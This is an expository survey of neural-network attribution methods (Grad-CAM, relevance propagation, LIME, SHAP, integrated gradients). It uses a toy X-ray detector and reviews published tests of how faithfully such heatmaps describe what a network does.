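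Suppose one filter responds to cloudy texture and has a weight of 2, and another responds to rib edges and has a weight of −1. A cell with activations of 0.8 and 0.3 gets 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3. A cell with 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, which becomes 0. The heatmap marks places where the network found patterns that raise the class score. It doesn't show evidence against the class, because the final step sets negative values to 0.

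Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they are computed from coarse feature maps. In VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the last convolutional layer outputs a grid of 14 by 14 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Software enlarges this grid to the image's size and blends neighbouring cells, so the smooth outline of a red patch on an X-ray may come mostly from the enlargement. A tiny nodule and the healthy tissue around it can fall within one cell.

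Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers were much worse at separating classes. They chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise, because the layers after it discard location. Their sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the enlarged heatmap by a map from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method. The fine detail in the combined map comes from guided backpropagation, which produces almost the same picture for "cat" as for "dog".

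Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It doesn't satisfy completeness because it averages gradients and removes negative values, so its scores need not add up to the output. It cannot be applied to the two-sign detector, which has no feature maps.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity to hand back through the network. The output unit starts with relevance equal to its own value. Each unit k then divides its relevance Rₖ among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum:

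Rⱼ = Σₖ [xⱼwⱼₖ / (Σᵢ xᵢwᵢₖ + bₖ + ε)] × Rₖ

Here xⱼ is the value of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight on its connection to unit k, and ε is a small number that prevents division by almost zero. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. The method divides relevance this way layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. It needs one forward pass and one modified backward pass, about as much computation as an input gradient.

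The term bₖ is the bias, a constant that a unit adds to its sum whatever the input. Relevance assigned to a bias never reaches a pixel. In the two-sign detector, the output is 1 − h, where h = max(0, 1 − a − b). For this patient h is 0, so the whole output comes from the constant 1. All the relevance is therefore assigned to that constant, and the scores for the two signs are (0, 0). Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that in ReLU networks, this version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the ε-rule, gives the same scores as gradient × input, apart from the effect of ε.

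*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) states that the method preserves total relevance exactly only if biases contribute nothing and the rule itself loses none. The ε-rule fails the second condition because ε absorbs a little relevance at every unit, as *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) also notes. Even so, descriptions of the method often present preserving the total as its defining property.

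Other rules divide the relevance differently. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives a formula for the γ-rule, which favours positive contributions by multiplying positive weights by 1 + γ. Under this rule, two networks that always give the same output can get different attributions if they are built differently. For example, the expression max(0, a + b) − max(0, a + b − 1) gives the same output as the original detector for every film, but with γ = 1 the original gets (0, 0) and the new version gets about (0.44, 0.44). Sundararajan and colleagues regard such differences as a defect, because networks that always behave alike should get the same attribution. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function the network computes.

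Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it propagates differences from a reference input. Between the clear film and the patient, 1 − a − b falls by 2 and h falls by 1. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of these changes, 1/2, where backpropagation would use the local slope of 0, and gives attributions of (0.5, 0.5). Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated integrated gradients well and ran much faster in most of their tests. DeepLIFT can lose completeness when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

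### LIME

LIME, or local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, build a simple model that imitates the black box near one input, and they use its weights as the attribution. For an image, the procedure first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the image with random patches greyed out and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear function g, in which each patch has one weight and is either on or off, by minimising

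Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over the copies z. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives more influence to copies at a small distance D from the original, and the user sets the width σ. To keep the explanation readable, the procedure limits the number of patches that can have a weight. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten for their example photographs.

The two signs have only four on/off combinations, with outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is

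g(a, b) = 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b

which makes the attribution (0.5, 0.5). The fit is wrong by 0.25 at every point and gives 1.25 for the patient, whose actual output is 1. The scores happen to add up to 1, but LIME does not have completeness in general. If each missing sign halves a copy's influence, the scores drop to a third each and their sum to two thirds. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, they approach the (0, 0) of occlusion. The width σ therefore moves the answer between two kinds of question, and a finished heatmap gives no sign of which width the user chose.

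LIME is slow for large networks. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain each image prediction from Inception, a large image classifier of the time. For a collection of 1,000 decision trees, an explanation using 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop. Current hardware is much faster, but LIME still needs many forward passes. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches cannot explain this, because the tone covers the whole picture. The brighter films from one hospital's machine would cause the same difficulty.

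### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. To apply it to a model, one adds the features one at a time and records how much each changes the output. The change depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

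The sum covers every group S of features that does not contain i. Here n is the number of features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The two signs can be added in only two orders. If a comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and b adds nothing. If b comes first, the roles are reversed. Each sign's average contribution is 0.5, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5). Shapley values always satisfy completeness, because the changes in every order add up to the difference between the starting and final outputs.

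Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to machine learning models. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one effect per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the effects add up to the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's effect never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination.

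Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature groups grows so quickly. Ten features form 1,024 groups, twenty form about a million, and the pixels of an image form far too many to evaluate. Most software therefore evaluates only a sample of the groups. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, fits a linear function to on/off samples as LIME does, but with weights that make the result equal the Shapley values if the fit covers every group. The weights are infinite for the full input and the empty one, which forces the fit through both points. In the example, the constant then becomes 0 instead of 0.25, and the fitted value for the patient is exactly 1. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for collections of decision trees.

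Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the two signs, but they don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(x₁, x₂), with a reference input of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between these inputs, x₁ is the smaller number and alone determines the output, so integrated gradients gives (1, 0). The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), because the output rises only when the second feature is added, whichever feature that is. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

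### Why none of the answers is a mistake

| Method | What it measures | Typical cost | Complete? | Two signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Effect of a tiny change | One forward and one backward pass | No | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion | Effect of removing one part | One forward pass per part | No | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change from the reference input | 20 to 300 gradients | Yes, apart from rounding | 0.5, 0.5 |
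| Grad-CAM | Where patterns that favour the class appear | One forward and a partial backward pass | No | Cannot run |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (ε-rule) | Share of the output, passed back by layer | One forward and one modified backward pass | Almost, without biases | 0, 0 |
| LIME | Weights of a simple imitation | Often thousands of forward passes | No | 0.5, 0.5 if unweighted |
| Shapley values | Average effect over all orders | 2ⁿ outputs if exact, fewer with sampling | Yes | 0.5, 0.5 |

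A doctor who wants to know whether clearing one lung will stop the alarm should look at occlusion, where the scores of zero correctly show that it won't. The gradient correctly shows that a slightly fainter shadow won't make a difference either. To explain what separates this patient from a healthy one, the doctor needs to account for the whole rise from 0 to 1. The two signs play identical parts in that rise, so it is natural to assign half to each.

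Mistakes arise when someone reads an answer to one question as an answer to another. The zeros do not mean that the network ignores the lungs, and the 0.5 does not mean that the output will fall by half if one lung clears. Two other detectors show how much the credit leaves out. One requires both signs and computes max(0, a + b − 1), while the other takes their average:

| Detector | Integrated gradients and Shapley values | Occlusion |
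|---|---|---|
| Either sign suffices | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Both signs are necessary | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Credit is the same for all three, although a doctor would want to treat their alarms quite differently. Occlusion distinguishes them here, but its scores add up to 0, 2 and 1 when the output is 1 each time, so they can't serve as shares of the output. A developer who can run both methods would learn more than from either alone.

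### The choice of reference input

Completeness fixes the total only after someone has chosen what to compare with. Suppose that the second sign, b, is an old scar that half of a hospital's patients have, and that a is normally absent. A clear film is then only one of several reasonable references. Integrated gradients gives the same patient at (1, 1) these scores:

| Reference input | Output there | Score of a | Score of b |
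|---|---|---|---|
| Clear film, (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Film with the scar, (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of these films, (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Both films in turn, scores averaged | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second row is all zeros because the detector gives 1 for the scar alone, which leaves no difference to divide. The last two rows have the same total but split it differently, although both could be described as comparing the patient with "the average". One uses an averaged film that belongs to no patient, while the other, known as expected gradients, uses real films and averages the results.

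Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users choose a reference input by asking themselves, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used an all-zero image, because that is the background of the pictures. For DNA they used either the background frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the original sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and gives an output close to zero. They warn against using an altered picture of another object that happens to score zero, since the attribution would then partly reflect the alterations.

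A black image meets both recommendations for many networks but causes a problem on X-rays. Integrated gradients multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the reference, so a pixel that is already black always gets zero. A collapsed lung shows up as an unusually dark area, so the most informative part of the film could receive almost no credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, describes the general fault as confusing "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". Using a blurred copy of the film or a set of healthy films as the reference would avoid this problem, but each changes what the scores mean. With a blurred copy, for example, large features that survive the blurring get little credit.

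Some methods use a reference that the user never sees. Gradient × input implicitly uses zero as the reference, and so does layer-wise relevance propagation with the ε-rule on ReLU networks, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out. LIME's grey patches and the grey square of Zeiler and Fergus are also references.

Computing v(S) in SHAP requires choosing how to fill in the absent features. Suppose a model uses only a patient's temperature, but temperature and pulse always rise together in the data. One version of SHAP draws the missing values independently of the known ones. It gives the pulse no credit, but it may run the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as a high fever with a resting pulse. The other version draws missing values that fit the known ones. A fast pulse then implies a fever, so the pulse gets half the credit even though the model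 never uses it. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which version to prefer, and they recommend that every publication state which one it used.

### Use on transformers and language models

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention layers update each token's numbers with a weighted mix of the other tokens' numbers, and compute the weights from the tokens themselves. Researchers still apply most of the methods above to these models, usually in adapted form. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), for instance, applies six attribution techniques to clinical language models, including removal, integrated gradients and versions of SHAP.

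Gradient methods transfer fairly directly from images to text, although a word can't change by a small amount as a pixel's brightness can. Software computes the gradient for each number in a token's embedding and combines these gradients into one score for the token. Integrated gradients also needs a reference input, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggested an embedding of zeros. This embedding corresponds to no actual word, so the points between it and the input don't correspond to real text.

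Layer-wise relevance propagation took more work to adapt to transformers. An attention layer multiplies the mixing weights by the tokens' numbers. Both factors depend on the input, and such products can make DeepLIFT lose completeness. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations for transformers applied the rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the other main component. A later version, AttnLRP, has rules for attention too. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) runs a closely related version on a forecasting model in a single modified backward pass. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP to find which parts of a prompt influence a language model that designs algorithms.

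*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that Shapley-based methods did consistently well on its evaluation metrics, followed by gradient methods. But *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the computation SHAP needs on long texts limits its large-scale use. A text of a few thousand tokens has as many features as a small image, and the model processing it may be thousands of times larger than an early image network.

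Attribution takes more computation when the model's answer is long. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) considers a model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about a picture with 50 regions. Covering each region in turn takes 50 forward passes over the whole text. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass to produce a single map for all 2,000 tokens together, but a separate map for each token would need many more backward passes. The paper's method estimates the maps from attention weights that the model has already computed. Some gradient-based methods can handle moderately long texts. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which also uses how the gradient itself changes, took 1,230 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens, or a little over a second each. Splitting the text into overlapping windows cut this to 690 seconds, with a modest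 loss in the paper's measure of faithfulness.

One way to reduce the number of features is to score whole passages, which suits assistants that answer from retrieved documents. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) measures the effect of leaving out one passage at a time and studies how few model runs are needed to estimate all these effects together. This is occlusion with documents in place of image patches, and it has the same problem with redundancy. If two documents contain the same fact, leaving out either one may change nothing, so both could score zero even though the answer depends on them. A user who checks sources by their scores might then discard the documents that support the answer.

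Researchers also use these methods to study a network's internal parts. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) observes that attribution patching, a popular way to find the components behind a behaviour, is equivalent to integrated gradients with a single step. *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients between the modules of a single transformer layer. Attribution graphs trace how features inside a model affect later features and finally the output, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) adapts them to long conversations. These methods help specialists understand a model's mechanisms, and their results look very different from a heatmap made for a doctor.

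Attribution also needs a number to explain, such as an image classifier's score for a class, and a written answer does not provide one. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) reports no knowledge of a well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. A common workaround is to fix the response and explain the probability the model assigns to it. *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores the same response twice, once with the original prompt and once with selected tokens masked, and divides the difference among those tokens so that their shares add up to the full difference. This restores completeness, but only for that exact wording of the response. If masking a passage only makes the model more likely to write "lung infection" instead of "pneumonia", the passage can still get a large score, although the diagnosis is the same.

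## Proofs and tests on models: do attributions describe the network?

Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the right total. People usually want to infer more from an attribution, such as whether the pneumonia output would fall if a shadow on the film were slightly fainter, or whether the network depends on a hospital's mark. Some of these inferences fail for mathematical reasons, whatever the network. Researchers can test others by damaging a network or an image and seeing how the maps and predictions change.

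### What complete scores cannot reveal

Take two models with a single feature x and a reference input of 0:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both models return 0 at the reference and 1 at x = 1. Because x is the only feature, every complete method gives it a score of 1 in both models. But at x = 1 the slope of f is +1, while the slope of g is 3 − 4x = −1, so raising x to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.88. Nobody could tell from the score of 1 whether increasing x would raise or lower the output.

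With several features, a method could satisfy completeness and still reveal the difference by moving credit from one feature to another. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a second condition, linearity. Roughly, if a model is the sum of two simpler models, its attribution must be the sum of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

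We can add the term 2x(1 − x) to any network, where x is a feature that equals 1 for this patient and 0 in the reference input. The term is zero at both values, so integrated gradients and Shapley values assign it a score of zero, and by linearity every feature's score stays the same. But the term lowers the slope at x = 1 by 2. For example, adding it to f gives g, because x + 2x(1 − x) = 3x − 2x². A larger multiple of the term would lower the slope further, and a negative multiple would raise it.

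Suppose someone has a rule for guessing from the scores whether the output rises or falls with x. The rule has to treat f and g alike. If it answers "rises" with probability p, it is right about f with probability p and right about g with probability 1 − p. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for any class of models rich enough to contain such pairs, which neural networks easily are:

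sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity here is the rule's worst-case chance of recognising a rising model, and specificity is its worst-case chance of recognising a falling one. Deciding by coin toss gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

The result also applies to finding shortcuts and to telling people what they could change to get a better outcome. If a network contained the term 2x(1 − x), where x is the brightness of a hospital's mark, the mark would get a score of zero although the output depends on it. If a lender's model has the same shape as g, an applicant who learns that her savings added a point to her credit score could lose points by saving more.

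The theorem covers the worst case and does not establish how often trained networks bend like g between the reference and the input. A linear model never bends, so dividing a feature's score by the change in that feature gives exactly the slope. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found results close to chance in experiments on eight datasets, so the problem is not confined to contrived functions.

Completeness still holds, because a score of 1 is the correct share of the rise from 0 to 1. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. It gives +1 for f and −1 for g, which correctly describes the effect of a tiny change, but it too can mislead about larger ones. At x = 0.5 both models have a slope of 1, but moving from there to x = 1 adds 0.5 to f and nothing to g.

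Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Here two runs, at 1 and 1.1, are enough. This works well when there are few changes to try. An X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels, so an attribution map could still be useful for choosing which changes to test, as long as someone then tests them. Testing is even more important because a developer can deliberately build a model with misleading attributions.

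### Scrambled networks

If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

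When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random values, maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even when no learned weights remained. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". The networks memorised more than 95 percent of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. A developer can't use such a method to find a fault in a network, because a broken network and a working one produce nearly the same map.

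Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces the outlines in an image without any trained network. The two looked very similar, which helps explain why people found guided backpropagation convincing. A crisp outline of the heart and ribs on an X-ray would look sensible to a radiologist whatever the network was doing.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. In their maps of one photograph, the shape of a junco, a small bird, was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high when the scores' signs were ignored, but it dropped to zero almost at once when they were included. With a black reference input, both methods give black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights, so the shape of a handwritten digit survives. A single-colour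 heatmap that shows only the size of each score would hide the change in signs.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the test's outcome depends on how one randomises the weights, and suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and so add noise to its gradients. A map could then change because it has become noisier. A faithful map might also stay similar after randomisation, because a convolutional network with random filters still responds to edges to some extent and the map might show them.

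A method can pass the weight-randomisation test and still be unfaithful. For example, a procedure that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image transformer, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and says this suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

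### Removing the highlighted pixels

A more demanding check is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. But deletion also produces images unlike any the network was trained on, which can itself lower accuracy. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour cut a standard classifier's accuracy from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5 percent. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first network had failed mainly because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

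Hooker and colleagues' test, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image and trains new networks from scratch. If an attribution map ranks the important pixels highest, accuracy should fall further than it does after random deletion. They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good, but with retraining it held steady until the informative features began to be removed.

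They then tested the methods on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, training five networks for each condition. The table shows percent accuracy after they removed the top 90 percent of pixels. Lower accuracy is a better result for the method.

| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| At random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
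| Edge filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The three basic methods did worse than chance in every column. The two successful methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, both compute gradients for noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, was no better than chance and often worse than a single gradient.

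Part of the failure arose because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so a pixel with a strongly negative slope counted as one of the least important and stayed in the image. When they squared the scores first, the basic methods did slightly better than chance. "Worse than random" is therefore too harsh a description of gradient maps that show absolute values, but the evidence in their favor is still weak.

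Retraining also produces a new network, and Nielsen and colleagues object that this is not the network the map was meant to explain. Suppose the pneumonia network relies entirely on a hospital's mark, and a faithful map highlights only the mark. Researchers delete the mark and train a new network, which learns to use the lungs and does just as well. The map fails the test even though it correctly showed what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues accept that the networks differ and that redundant information can hide a good ranking. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative. That seems fair, but it leaves a failure harder to interpret than a pass.

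A method may pass the remove-and-retrain test partly because its maps are smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on small photographs and found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, and when they blurred their own maps, the scores became similar to Grad-CAM's. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble one another, so a retrained network can fill in scattered holes more easily than one large gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; new version presented at a 2026 workshop) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in this test and in a later variant called ROAD. Researchers still use the test widely, so a newer method's good score may partly reflect its smoother maps.

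Other tests don't require retraining. Deletion starts from the full image and removes the highest-ranked pixels, while insertion starts from a blank image and adds them. A faithful map should do well on both, but Nielsen and colleagues found that the two tests gave contradictory results on 5,000 small photographs. Their alternative adds a faint copy of the map to the image and measures the fall in accuracy. The plain gradient did best, roughly as expected, because it is by definition the direction in which a tiny change moves the output fastest. Each test, like each attribution method, relies on a particular definition of "importance".

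### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can work around the lack of a known right answer by planting a shortcut in a network's training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, one network had to sort children by bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers added a hospital tag reading "MGH" to all the training X-rays of children before puberty. They used a striped pattern or a blurred background in other versions of the data.

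They added each network's shortcut to images from other classes to confirm that the network had learned it. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this changed the prediction to the matching class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if the rate was below 10 percent for every shortcut.

The known-shortcut test uses images that contain the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their similarity score is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A useful method should score high for the network that relies on the tag and low for the normal network, which ignores it.

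| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, ignores the tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

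The methods highlight the tag when the network uses it, but they highlight it almost as much when the network ignores it. On dogs, the gradient highlights it more when the network ignores it. An auditor who sees the tag highlighted may therefore reject a sound network. The scores may be too high, because the ideal map is blank almost everywhere and any mostly blank map may resemble it. But this would raise the scores in every row, so correcting for it would not reveal a clear gap between them.

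Guided backpropagation scored highest at finding the tag, although it failed the test with scrambled weights. A tag has sharp edges, so a method that traces edges will highlight it in any network. This is probably also why guided backpropagation gave the most convincing false alarms on the two sets of X-rays.

The blurred background was harder. All four methods struggled to indicate that a network relied on it, even on images that contained the blur.

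An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at films without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this case by comparing the shortcut network's maps with the normal network's on clean images. The similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown shortcut. Participants in their user study also did not conclusively reject the defective networks when nobody had warned them about the shortcut.

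The conclusion is sound, but the similarity scores are weak support for it. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. The auditor's real difficulty is that a map of a film without a tag cannot highlight the tag, and that there is usually no normal network to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies with a new way to measure the difference and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts after all. But measuring such a difference requires examples of both normal networks and networks that rely on a shortcut, which a hospital that has bought one product doesn't have.

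When someone already suspects a shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on images that contain it and for the class that the shortcut predicts. They used a simpler test to check the networks, pasting the tag onto other images and counting how many predictions changed. This distinguished the two kinds of network without any attribution.

### Disagreement between methods

In practice, people often compute several attributions and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the most important features were different, came in a different order or had opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed.

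Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. One measure is the share of top k features that two lists have in common. Another counts only the shared features that have the same rank and sign in both lists.

One of their datasets described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods agreed somewhat more on which features were in the top five, but this is easy because any two lists of five out of seven features share at least three, and two random lists share about 3.6 on average.

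The methods disagreed more when there were more features. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words each method picked for a network that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the parts being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Neighbouring pixels are nearly interchangeable, so their exact order may mean little. Two methods could order them quite differently and still highlight the same general area.

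Disagreement between methods does not prove that any of them is unfaithful. On the defendant data and a second dataset about loan applicants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. Koenen and Wright's explanation fits this pattern well, because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. Krishna and colleagues suspect that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods go wrong in different ways. Both explanations could be true, but users don't know which applies. In an online study by the same group, 86 percent of responses showed that people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

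When attribution methods disagree, one response is to change the network. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models for agreement between explanations as well as for accuracy, with a setting that controls how much agreement counts. This could be useful if it leads to a simpler function, since many methods give the same result on linear models. But agreement doesn't show that the explanations are faithful, because two methods that miss the same thing will agree on a wrong explanation. Developers would still need to test the maps against the network and check how much the extra training goal reduces accuracy.

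### Different networks, different maps

Attributions can also differ between networks when the attribution method stays the same. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) studied networks that predict how authentic people find an AI-generated image. They used 1,367 images with human ratings and six existing image networks of different designs. They kept each network's learned features fixed and trained a small add-on to predict the ratings, ten times per design, with different random starting points and data splits. They then computed attribution maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that masks parts of the image.

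Several designs predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80 percent of the highest correlation possible given the inconsistency of human ratings. Retraining one of these designs usually produced similar maps. Two of the designs had mainly learned to judge image quality, which tends to correlate with authenticity. Among the rest, maps from different designs generally agreed only weakly, even when the designs predicted the ratings equally well.

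This problem can arise even when the maps are faithful, because two networks may use different parts of an image to reach the same answer. The result counts against using a map to draw conclusions about anything beyond the network itself. Re Depaolini and Hasson had hoped to learn which cues people use when they judge an image, and they conclude that maps from a successful model are weak evidence about this. A radiologist who hopes to learn from a heatmap which signs of a disease matter would face the same difficulty, because the highlighted areas might well change if the hospital replaced its pneumonia network with an equally accurate one.

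The study shows that good predictions do not guarantee a single explanation, but it is a limited guide to medicine. The images were not medical, the dataset was small, and the networks could adapt only through the add-on. Training whole networks on X-rays might bring their maps closer together or drive them further apart.

### Overlap with radiologists' outlines

In radiology, the usual test is to compare a heatmap with an expert's drawing. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) did this for seven methods and ten findings, including fluid around the lung, collapsed lungs and medical devices such as pacemakers. Two radiologists drew the outlines used as the correct answers. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to measure how closely experts agree.

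The main measure divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover together. If a heatmap and a drawing each cover 100 squares and share 50 of them, the result is 50/150, or 0.33. The hit rate is more lenient and counts a map as a hit if its hottest point falls inside the drawing. In one film, the overlap for fluid around the lung was 0.08, but the map still counted as a hit.

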